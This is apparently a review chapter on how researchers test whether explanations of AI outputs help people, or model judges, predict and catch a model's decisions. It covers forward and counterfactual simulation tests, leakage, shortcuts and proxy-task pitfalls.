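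Röber and colleagues count the improved estimates as better understanding of the model. That interpretation is doubtful because people can also improve their estimates by moving closer to an AI that is usually more accurate than they are. In a later block, the people who had seen ranges chose to rely on the AI more often, at least when they had all the facts about a house. The study did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it can't show whether that extra reliance was justified.

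Other researchers have also stopped assuming that understanding guarantees good judgement. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) lists three separate requirements for an explanation: it should help people understand the AI, recognise its uncertainty and trust it to the right degree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) suggests that its own explanations may have met only the first, though participants were not asked how well they thought they understood the explanations.

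Studies fairly often find that explanations fail to help people catch errors. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that explaining individual predictions improved neither people's accuracy with an AI's help nor their sense of when to trust it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. By contrast, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) found that people who saw a model's workings made somewhat smaller errors on average when forecasting demand for bikes. That is compatible with the house-price results, because average error can fall even if people miss the occasional large mistake.

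There is less evidence that explanations make people worse at catching errors. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations using rules or examples often made people rely more on an AI even when it was wrong. The evidence that showing people a model's workings makes them worse at catching its errors comes largely from the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. They found this effect in three of their four experiments, but they tested lay participants on a simple formula, using a few flats that it mispriced for the same reason, which was that it gave too much weight to bathrooms.

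## Hase and Bansal's before-and-after test of whether explanations help people predict a model

Few AI systems have a formula as short as the one in the house-price experiments, so researchers more often explain one output at a time, for example by listing the words in a film review that most affected the output. Testing whether such explanations help people predict a system is hard, because people can often predict it without them. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed an experiment that blocks the most obvious ways to predict the system without an explanation. They score a type of explanation by how much more accurately people predict the system after seeing it.

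### The two procedures

The forward test has four phases:

1. Participants study 16 examples. Each shows the input, the correct answer and the model's output, but no explanation.
2. Without looking back at the examples, they predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, now with an explanation of each output.
4. Again without looking back, they predict the outputs for the same inputs as in phase 2.

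The score is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2. Someone who gets 20 of 32 predictions right before the explanations and 24 after them goes from 62.5% to 75%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points.

The counterfactual test has two rounds. In both, participants see an input, its correct answer, the model's output and an edited version of the input, then predict the model's output for the edited version. The second round repeats the cases and adds an explanation of the model's output for the original input. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed both kinds of simulation in 2017, wanted people to make the edits. Hase and Bansal used a program instead, which is easier on a large scale.

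In one case the original review was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model classed as positive. The program changed it to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", which the model also classed as positive. Among people who saw one of two kinds of explanation, three of six answers were right before the explanations and five of six were right after them. One kind listed "funny" and "moment" as important positive words. Both words were still in the edited review, so there was good reason to expect the same output.

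The forward test also requires participants to remember what they learned from 16 explanations, which some told the researchers was difficult. In the counterfactual test, participants can still see the explanation when they make their prediction.

### Closing the shortcuts

An explanation leaks the answer when a person can read the output from it. Anyone reading Ana's loan letter, for example, would predict a refusal, even without knowing what a weight is. In three earlier studies, people made predictions about the same inputs that the explanations covered. Hase and Bansal's forward test avoids leakage by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on another. In the counterfactual test, the explanation covers an output that participants can already see.

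Some researchers want to test an explanation together with the input it belongs to, so they have to measure leakage instead of preventing it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, count a written explanation as leaking if an observer can name the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. For example, a question asks what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and "exhaustion" is one of the options. An explanation that such runners are likely to be exhausted gives the answer away. For each case, Hase and colleagues work out whether the observer does better with the input and the explanation than with the input alone. They then calculate:

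score = ½ × (average gain in leaking cases + average gain in other cases)

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 don't change it. The plain average gain is 24 points, but the adjusted score is 15. The leaking cases still count because Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself. They estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

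Participants can also do well by solving the task themselves. Suppose Ella takes a forward test with 100 film reviews, and the model has judged 80 of them correctly, close to the accuracy of Hase and Bansal's model (about 81%). Ella ignores the model and just decides whether each review is positive. If she is always right, she matches the model on 80 reviews both before and after seeing explanations. Her before-and-after score is therefore zero, although her 80% after seeing explanations could be mistaken for good understanding if it were the only score reported.

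Subtracting the earlier score isn't always enough. Suppose instead that Ella starts out judging only 80% of reviews correctly, whether or not the model is right about them. She matches the model on 64 of the 80 reviews it gets right and, by making the same mistake, on 4 of the 20 it gets wrong. The words highlighted in the explanations then make her a better reader of film reviews, and she judges all 100 correctly. She now matches the model on 80, a gain of 12 points, although she has learned nothing about the model. The gain disappears if the test contains equal numbers of right and wrong outputs:

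| Test reviews | Matches before | Matches after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right on 80, wrong on 20 | 64 + 4 = 68 | 80 + 0 = 80 | +12 |
| Model right on 50, wrong on 50 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 50 + 0 = 50 | 0 |

Hase and Bansal balanced their forward test in this way and checked that participants understood the balancing. In the counterfactual test, each edit was equally likely to change the model's output or leave it unchanged, so people could do no better than chance by always predicting the original output.

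Finally, participants had to predict the model's output for every input. A rule such as "reviews containing the word 'bittersweet' are positive" applies to very few reviews. If participants could skip the rest, explanations made of narrow rules would look more useful than they are.

### What helped

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three and tested ten of the rest a second time with new data and a new type of explanation. This gave them 39 tests and 2,166 responses, 1,103 from forward tests and 1,063 from counterfactual tests. Some participants predicted whether a model would class a film review as positive or negative. Others saw rows of facts about a person, known as tabular data, and predicted whether a model would put that person's income above $50,000 a year.

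Each participant saw one of five types of explanation:

- **LIME** approximates the model's behaviour around one input with a simple weighted sum, and lists the five features used in the sum with their weights.
- **Anchor** gives a rule that nearly guarantees the same output whenever it applies, such as the presence of a certain word.
- **Decision Boundary** shows a series of small edits that ends with a different output.
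- **Prototype** is a model that classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples, and it displays the closest one.
- **Composite** combines the other four.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The columns for reviews and income combine both tests, and the columns for the tests combine both kinds of data. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
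|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Accuracy before explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

LIME helped people predict the income model, and Prototype helped in counterfactual tests. No method clearly helped with film reviews, and showing people all the explanations together did not clearly help in any test. Prototype's result is hard to compare with the others because people who saw its explanations were predicting a different model.

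These results are weaker evidence than the asterisks suggest. Two of the table's 20 comparisons are significant, but at the usual 5% threshold about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect. The other 18 results are also uncertain. The margins of error run from about 8 to 13 points either way, so the test could easily have missed an explanation that raised accuracy by 5 points.

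Participants' accuracy before seeing explanations was surprisingly high, averaging almost 70%. Someone who always gave the correct answer in the balanced forward test would score 50%. Even if participants matched all of the model's correct outputs, they must also have predicted about 39% of its mistakes. Perhaps they learned to do this from the 16 unexplained examples, or perhaps the same tricky inputs misled both people and the model. In either case, balancing did not bring accuracy down to chance, so the first round of predictions was still necessary.

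One failure suggests why explanations of a single output may not help people predict new cases. The model classed a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive. The program changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and replaced two other words, and the output became negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after people saw the explanations. Anchor's rule was that a review containing "bittersweet" would be positive, so it didn't apply to the edited review. LIME gave the edited words weights too small to suggest that changing them would matter.

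### Ratings and usefulness

Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME had the highest average rating for film reviews, at 4.8, although it raised participants' accuracy on them by only one percentage point. Composite explanations were among the best rated for both kinds of data.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to get the matching counterfactual prediction right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. For income, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero, so the ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped, though Hase and Bansal note that this does not show there is no relationship.

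Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, reused the forward test and found a sharper conflict between usefulness ratings and accuracy. Their 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, predicted whether a detector would label a text as written by a person or a machine. People who saw LIME explanations rated them more useful than other participants rated SHAP, a similar method, or Anchor. But the LIME group's accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4%, while the other two groups improved slightly but not significantly. LIME's explanations of these detectors may have been wrong. In a separate check on texts spliced from human and machine writing, LIME picked out the right kind of sentence no more often than random scores did.

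### Practice and the missing control group

Hase and Bansal seem to overstate their case when they write that any improvement in the second round can come only from the explanations. By then, participants have studied the examples twice and are answering the same questions again, so they might improve through practice or get worse through tiredness. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that the design makes it hard to separate the effect of explanations from growing familiarity, but argue that it still allows a fair comparison between methods. A separate group that goes through all the phases without explanations would show how much scores change through repetition alone.

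Colin and colleagues (2022) used such a group to test heatmaps for images with 1,150 online participants. *CRAFT* (2022) describes their procedure and applies it to a newer kind of explanation. In each of three sessions, people studied images with the model's outputs and explanations, tried to work out the rule, and predicted the outputs for new images. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations. A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

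| Task | Accuracy without explanations | Best heatmap's utility | CRAFT's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 1.34 | 1.53 |
| Types of leaf | 75.2% | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 59.9% | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The husky-and-wolf model had a bias for people to discover. Heatmaps are well suited to revealing a bias in which part of the image the model relies on, such as the snow behind a wolf. The best heatmap method raised average accuracy on this task to 82.5%. On the foxes, which Colin and colleagues chose because the model fails on them in complex ways, no heatmap method did meaningfully better than no explanation.

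*CRAFT* suggests the problem is that heatmaps show where the important region is but not what the model found there. Its explanations add groups of image patches that share a feature the model uses. These raised accuracy to 94.5% for huskies and wolves but did worse than no explanation for the foxes, so failing to show what the model found can't be the whole problem. Heatmaps would have seemed successful if Colin and colleagues had tested only huskies and wolves.

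### Editing instead of predicting

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, returned to having people make the edits. Their 173 participants worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, while the models are almost 90% accurate, so judging the reviews oneself is a poor way to predict a model's answers.

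In training, participants guessed the model's output for a hotel review. They then had three minutes to reword the review so that the model became less confident in its output or switched to the other one, without changing the guest's opinion of the hotel. Highlighted words served as the explanation, and the highlights and the model's confidence updated as participants typed. A test review with no explanation followed every two training reviews, so participants had less to remember than in Hase and Bansal's test.

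No explanation significantly improved people's predictions, which were right between 53% and 61% of the time in every group. The groups did differ when they edited reviews to lower a model's confidence. One model, BERT, is a neural network for language that is too complex to explain directly, so Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-weighting model to imitate it. They showed participants the 20 words that counted most towards each label, along with highlights. On test reviews, this group reduced BERT's confidence by an average of 23.6 points, against 9.2 for people who had trained without explanations. They also changed its output on 32% of reviews, against 12%. Neither LIME nor integrated gradients, another method for scoring words, helped on the test reviews.

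Yet the people who were best at editing predicted BERT correctly only 56% of the time, about the same as the group without explanations. Arora and colleagues argue that people may learn a few of a model's associations without knowing how it combines them, which is enough to push its output in one direction but not to predict the output for a whole review. If so, a prediction test can miss partial understanding. The editing test also has a weakness, because someone can lower the model's confidence by inserting words from a memorised list. Around one edit in five used the listed words.

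### What later studies changed

Researchers have mostly continued to test people without the explanations, as in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, but have changed other parts of the design. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) also alternated learning and testing, and adjusted scores for each question's difficulty. They used the same income data as Hase and Bansal to compare a written report with a chat window in which people chose their own questions. The chat group predicted the model better at the end, though the groups did not differ in how well they thought they understood it.

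That result comes from 107 of the 200 people recruited. Mindlin and colleagues excluded some of the others because they justified their final predictions with "work-life balance", a random value added to the data as an attention check. Some of those people may have been paying attention but misunderstood the model, in which case the study left out misunderstandings it was meant to count.

*Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) used the four phases with 241 people at a university, who predicted whether a model would accept a review as being about chocolate bars. The researchers balanced the two kinds of review but not the model's right and wrong outputs. The three groups scored between 70% and 76% before the explanations and between 70% and 73% after them, with changes of −3.4, −0.5 and +0.4 points. The researchers suggest that people were judging for themselves whether each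 review was about chocolate bars, even though the instructions repeatedly told them to predict the model.

Even balancing may not be enough when language models replace human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that they could score above 70% on several balanced datasets with no examples or explanations. Hiding the category names stopped them from solving the task directly but brought leakage back, because the best-scoring "explanation" then merely revealed the hidden names. Poché and colleagues recommend including even more errors by the model being explained, and adding an explanation that only leaks the answer as a baseline that other explanations should beat.

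## Predicting a language model's answers, with people and with models as judges

A language model can explain an answer in ordinary sentences and give a general reason that readers can apply to cases the explanation doesn't mention. But the model produces the explanation in the same way as any other text, so the stated reason may not be the one behind its answer. Counterfactual simulation can reveal this mismatch by having people read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then predict the model's answer to a related question.

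*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes asking GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, which contains bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it would lead readers to predict the wrong answer about pork belly.

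### Generality and precision

Chen and colleagues score explanations on two measures. They have language models write follow-up questions and keep those for which a person can infer the model's answer from the explanation. Write *n* for the number of questions kept, *h*(*q*) for the answer the person infers to question *q*, *m*(*q*) for the model's actual answer, and *s*(*q*, *r*) for the similarity of two questions on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

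precision = (number of questions for which *h*(*q*) = *m*(*q*)) ÷ *n*

generality = 1 − (average of *s*(*q*, *r*) over all pairs of different questions)

Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The follow-up questions are whether sparrows, penguins, ostriches and bats can fly. Bats aren't birds, so the explanation implies nothing about them and that question doesn't count. The reader infers a yes for the other three. If the model answers yes for sparrows but no for penguins and ostriches, the explanation's precision is 1/3.

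One of the similarity measures used to calculate generality divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. The other pairs have the same similarity, so the generality is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Follow-up questions on more varied subjects would raise it. A good explanation needs both generality and precision, since one that covers almost nothing can still be precise. In the experiments, the two were essentially uncorrelated.

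People disagree about what an explanation implies. One model's explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought they could use this to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to infer an answer only if the explanation implied one, using their own general knowledge to fill any gaps.

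Precision averaged about 80% on StrategyQA, a collection of yes-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. This figure is hard to judge because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people predict the answers without an explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the follow-ups were about as hard, someone who knew the correct answers could have done almost as well by ignoring the explanations and assuming the model was right. But the annotators seem to have relied on the explanations even when these were misleading, because precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen.

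Precision was also unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, with a correlation of about 0.01. Noisy ratings can't fully account for this, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39. So training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not make its answers easier to predict.

Letting annotators fill gaps with their own knowledge causes another problem. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, discuss a model that explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a person has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. A wrong prediction might therefore reflect a gap in the model's knowledge of banknotes rather than a fault in the explanation.

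### People and model judges on the same questions

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth asked people and language models to predict a model's answers to altered StrategyQA questions, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Some explanations were step-by-step reasoning written before the answer, and others were justifications written after it.

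The human study used 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered, each with seven altered versions. The 28 volunteers ranged from bachelor's to doctoral students, and most used language models often. They had to guess yes or no every time, and the instructions stressed that they should predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong. The table shows how often they were right.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
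|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts ("given that this animal is a large wild tiger") | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term (a sports car instead of a car) | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word of degree ("some birds" instead of "all birds") | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption ("if there were no king of France") | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
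| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Each kind of question had 100 predictions, so the rows add up to 15 more correct predictions out of 700 with the explanations, a gain that could easily be chance. But the explanations raised participants' average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Participants also wrote down their reasons, which suggest that explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned that American schools provide free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict the answer to a question about guaranteed lunches. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant wrongly predicted the model's answer about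 police officers.

Hong and Roth also gave the prediction task to two language models, which they call judges. The explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and about 15 for the stronger one (GPT-4.1). Both gains are much larger than the two-point gain for people.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. People had to guess, but a judge could decline to, and Hong and Roth counted declining as a wrong prediction. When GPT-4 wrote both the step-by-step explanations and the follow-up questions, the weaker judge attempted 57% of the predictions without the explanations and 91% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the predictions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin each time it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead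 of 33. That is still much more than the one point people gained on follow-up questions written by GPT-4.

The size of the gain also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. When GPT-4 justified its answers afterwards, the explanations raised the stronger judge's accuracy by 25.5 points on questions with a replaced key term but by only 1.8 points on questions with added facts. The judge was already right on 80% of the questions with added facts, so it had less room to improve. People, however, gained most on these questions. A researcher who used only one kind of alteration could have concluded that the explanations were very useful or nearly useless, depending on the alteration. A model judge would also have been a poor guide to which alterations suit people.

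Judges often anchor on the model's first answer, repeating it as their prediction for the follow-up question. Explanations usually made them do this less. With GPT-4's after-the-fact justifications and follow-up questions written by GPT-4, both judges repeated wrong first answers about 30 points less often. But when the stronger judge read Llama 3.3's after-the-fact justifications, it repeated wrong answers slightly more often on five of the seven kinds of question. Because the task is to predict the model, abandoning a wrong answer helps only if the model abandons it too. A model that has made a mistake may well make it again, so the reduction may not be the helpful correction that Hong and Roth consider it.

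### Whether the explanation or the facts in it help

An explanation can improve predictions by revealing how the model decides or by supplying useful facts about the subject. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) offers some evidence on this by comparing feature attributions with written rationales. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge, GPT-5 mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions.

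The researchers produced the attributions by altering parts of the passage to see which mattered most to the model's answer. They then quoted those parts after a fixed phrase, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the judge predicted the model's exact answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
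| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Single words were almost useless, perhaps because they lack context. Knowing that the model relied on "Arthur" gives little help in predicting how it will answer a different question. Rewording the attributions made them more fluent, but the reworded versions were much less useful than quoting the sentence.

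Hong and Roth's prompts gave the judge the questions and the model's first answer but not the passage, so any explanation that quoted or retold part of the passage gave the judge new facts as well as a reason. To test how much the choice of sentence mattered, they also showed the judge randomly chosen sentences for Llama 3. These raised accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence, so selecting sentences by influence did help. The size of that benefit is uncertain, though, because the most influential sentence added only 3.9 points when DeepSeek-R1 was the judge.

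Step-by-step reasoning remained the most useful with either judge, but much of its benefit wasn't specific to the model that wrote it. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. Most of the improvement apparently came from information about the passage and the task.

Mayne and colleagues came to a similar result with newer models, though they draw a more optimistic conclusion. They turned records of patients, employees, bank customers and others into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each follow-up question used another real record that differed in at most two facts, which avoids the dollar-bill problem. The researchers tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Five predictors, some of them also among the 18, tried to predict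 each model's answers. The researchers measured the benefit of explanations as a share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the normalised gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations of their own answers produced normalised gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

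The researchers then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. In the five families they compared, normalised gains averaged 30% to 36% with the models' own explanations and 28% to 33% with the replacements. Mayne and colleagues take this consistent advantage as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so another model's explanation conveyed most of the useful information.

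An average gain can also hide harmful explanations. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so someone who believed the stated principle would have predicted wrongly.

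### Using language models instead of participants

Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive, and participants recruited online may secretly use AI. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini in place of people and ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. If language models responded to explanations as people do, researchers could compare far more explanations than they can in human studies.

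There is some evidence that model judges agree with people. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on StrategyQA about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (0.49 and 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the annotators were judging whether a text implied an answer, which is closer to a reading exercise than to learning how a system behaves. When Hong and Roth compared yes-no predictions in their January study, a model judge matched people only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would match about half the time. Model judges have also misjudged which explanations help people learn.

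*ConSim* tests explanations based on concepts, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers describe with words. In a classifier that sorts short biographies by profession, for example, a concept behind the label "dentist" might be described by the words "dentistry" and "teeth". A language model, called the simulator, replaces the participant. It receives a description of the task, sometimes with an overview of the important concepts, followed by examples of the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts, which come without explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's forward test, the classifier is wrong on half of the texts.

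When the simulator could see the real names of the categories, explanations made no clear difference to its predictions. Poché and colleagues suggested that GPT-4o mini was taking a shortcut and ignoring the concepts. They therefore hid the names, so that "Surgeon" became "Class_0", and explanations then clearly improved the predictions. The explanation methods ranked similarly with three different simulators, but the researchers acknowledged that they had no proof the ranking would be the same with people.

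In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a replication with four newer simulators and more kinds of explanation, including feature attributions and written rationales. They broadly reproduced the ranking but found stronger evidence that simulators solve the task themselves instead of using the explanation (the task knowledge shortcut). When simulators could see the category names, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets from the task description alone. Concept explanations generally raised three simulators' scores by one to three percentage points, while the fourth, Llama 3.1, tended to do worse with explanations.

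A score of 0.7 is surprisingly high for a test in which half the items are errors. Write *c* for the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches and *e* for the share of its errors that the simulator matches. Then:

score = ½*c* + ½*e*

Since *c* is at most 1, a score of 0.7 requires ½*e* to be at least 0.2, and so *e* to be at least 0.4. In a test of 20 texts, the classifier is right on 10 and wrong on 10. A simulator that scores 0.7 matches 14 of its outputs. At most 10 of those are correct outputs, so the simulator must match at least 4 of the 10 errors.

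Always giving the right answer would have earned only 0.5, so simulators that scored above 0.7 were making many of the same mistakes as the classifier, without having seen any of its outputs. As with Hase and Bansal's students, the same tricky inputs may have misled both, or some of the labels may be doubtful. Balancing right and wrong outputs removes the advantage of solving the task correctly, but a simulator can still score well by making the same mistakes as the model.

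On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the same shortcut produced low scores. Given only the task description, simulators judged more than 90% of the reviews correctly, so they matched the classifier only about half the time. Explanations did not change this. Across all the datasets, simulators gave the same prediction for 77% to 90% of texts under any two versions of the instructions, including versions with and without explanations. Telling them to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

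Simulators also scored no higher with good explanations than with poor ones. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept relevant to dentists with words such as "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth". Another used "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty" to describe a concept that counted against the label "dentist". A person would probably learn more from the first, but simulators averaged 71.2% with both.

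Hiding the category names blocks this shortcut, but an explanation can then help just by revealing what each label means. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a baseline that presents each category's name as if it were a concept, so that the explanation for "Class_0" is "surgeon". This gives no information about how the classifier decides or where it fails. Yet it scored 2 points above the best real concept method and 14 points above no explanation when the names were hidden, though it was no better than no explanation when they were visible. Removing the names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because related words such as "scalpel" would also give the category away.

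Poché and colleagues recommend including more errors than correct outputs, which lowers the score a simulator can get from its own knowledge of the task and leaves more room for explanations to help. If four items in five were errors, a simulator that matched every correct output and 40% of the errors would score 52%, compared with 70% if half the items were errors. Poché and colleagues also advise researchers to add a baseline that only leaks the labels, repeat the test with enough different samples, and report each effect's size along with its statistical significance. The tasks should be new or difficult enough that a simulator can't rely on what it learned in training. On GoEmotions, whose categories include near-synonyms such as "anger" and "annoyance", simulators did worse without explanations and gained more from them.

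Their last recommendation is to use several simulators, report each one's results separately and favour more capable models. The replication tested only models of up to 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and none reasoned step by step before answering. A more capable simulator may make better use of an explanation, but it will also know more about the task. In Hong and Roth's January study, the stronger judge predicted more answers correctly without explanations and gained only half as much from them as the weaker judge did.

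## The fat-content experiments: when ratings and stand-in tasks mislead

Participants asked to predict what a system will do have to study its explanations, but a doctor or loan officer making a decision can ignore them. Predicting the system is a stand-in task, usually called a proxy task, which researchers use as a simpler substitute for the real decision. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether a stand-in task and a real decision favour the same explanations, and whether people perform best with the explanations they rate most highly.

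### Two tasks with the same meals

Participants on Mechanical Turk saw photographs of 24 meals. For each one, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Example-based explanations showed four other meals that the AI classed as similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, so that people could apply general knowledge, such as that bacon is fatty. Either kind could reveal an error, such as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, or listed avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

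In the stand-in task, participants learned each meal's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 people for this task and kept 183. In the decision task, participants judged the fat content themselves. The researchers recruited 113 people for it and kept 102, of whom 18 had no AI, 19 saw the AI's recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations had examples for half the meals and ingredient lists for the other half.

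| | Predicting: examples | Predicting: ingredients | Deciding: examples | Deciding: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Right answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decision preferred the examples, while people who made the decision themselves preferred the ingredient lists. The differences in trust were small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

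The AI helped people make the right decision, raising their accuracy from 46% without it to 68% with bare recommendations and 74% with explanations. When the AI was correct, people did about equally well with both kinds of explanation (78% with examples and 81% with ingredients). When it was wrong, they did much better with examples. Yet in the decision task, people trusted and preferred the ingredient explanations, which left them worse at catching mistakes. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI didn't differ between the two kinds, so those ratings couldn't be used to detect this difference either.

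On the stand-in task, people predicted the AI correctly 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation, which would have led a researcher to expect no difference between them. The task was also a weak test of the explanations, because someone who ignored them and compared the true fat content with the threshold would have matched the AI about 75% of the time. Participants did worse than this, so they were probably trying to use the explanations and often misreading them. The task also had no control group.

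The accuracy gap between explanations on the AI's mistakes is based on few answers. If the AI erred on six of the 24 meals, as in the stand-in task, each of the 65 participants saw about three mistakes with each kind of explanation. Participants would then have given roughly 123 correct answers out of 195 with examples and 94 out of 195 with ingredients.

### Effort as an explanation

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because people avoid mental effort when they can. In the stand-in task, participants had to work through every explanation. 61% said the ingredient lists took more thought, and participants preferred the easier kind. In the decision task, they could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and the researchers suspect that many did this with the ingredient lists. A long list might also have made the AI look more competent.

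This is plausible, but they reported effort ratings only for the stand-in task. Alternatively, the photographs may have made mistakes easier to see, as the blue highlight did in the maze experiment. For example, someone could tell at a glance that something was wrong when four pictures of fries appeared beside a picture of churros.

Eleven other people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, which resembles the ratings from the stand-in task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking made these people engage more with the explanations. If so, thinking aloud, a common method for studying how people use explanations, changes how they use them. But the group was tiny, and its members tended to accept more of the AI's mistakes when shown examples, the reverse of the online result.

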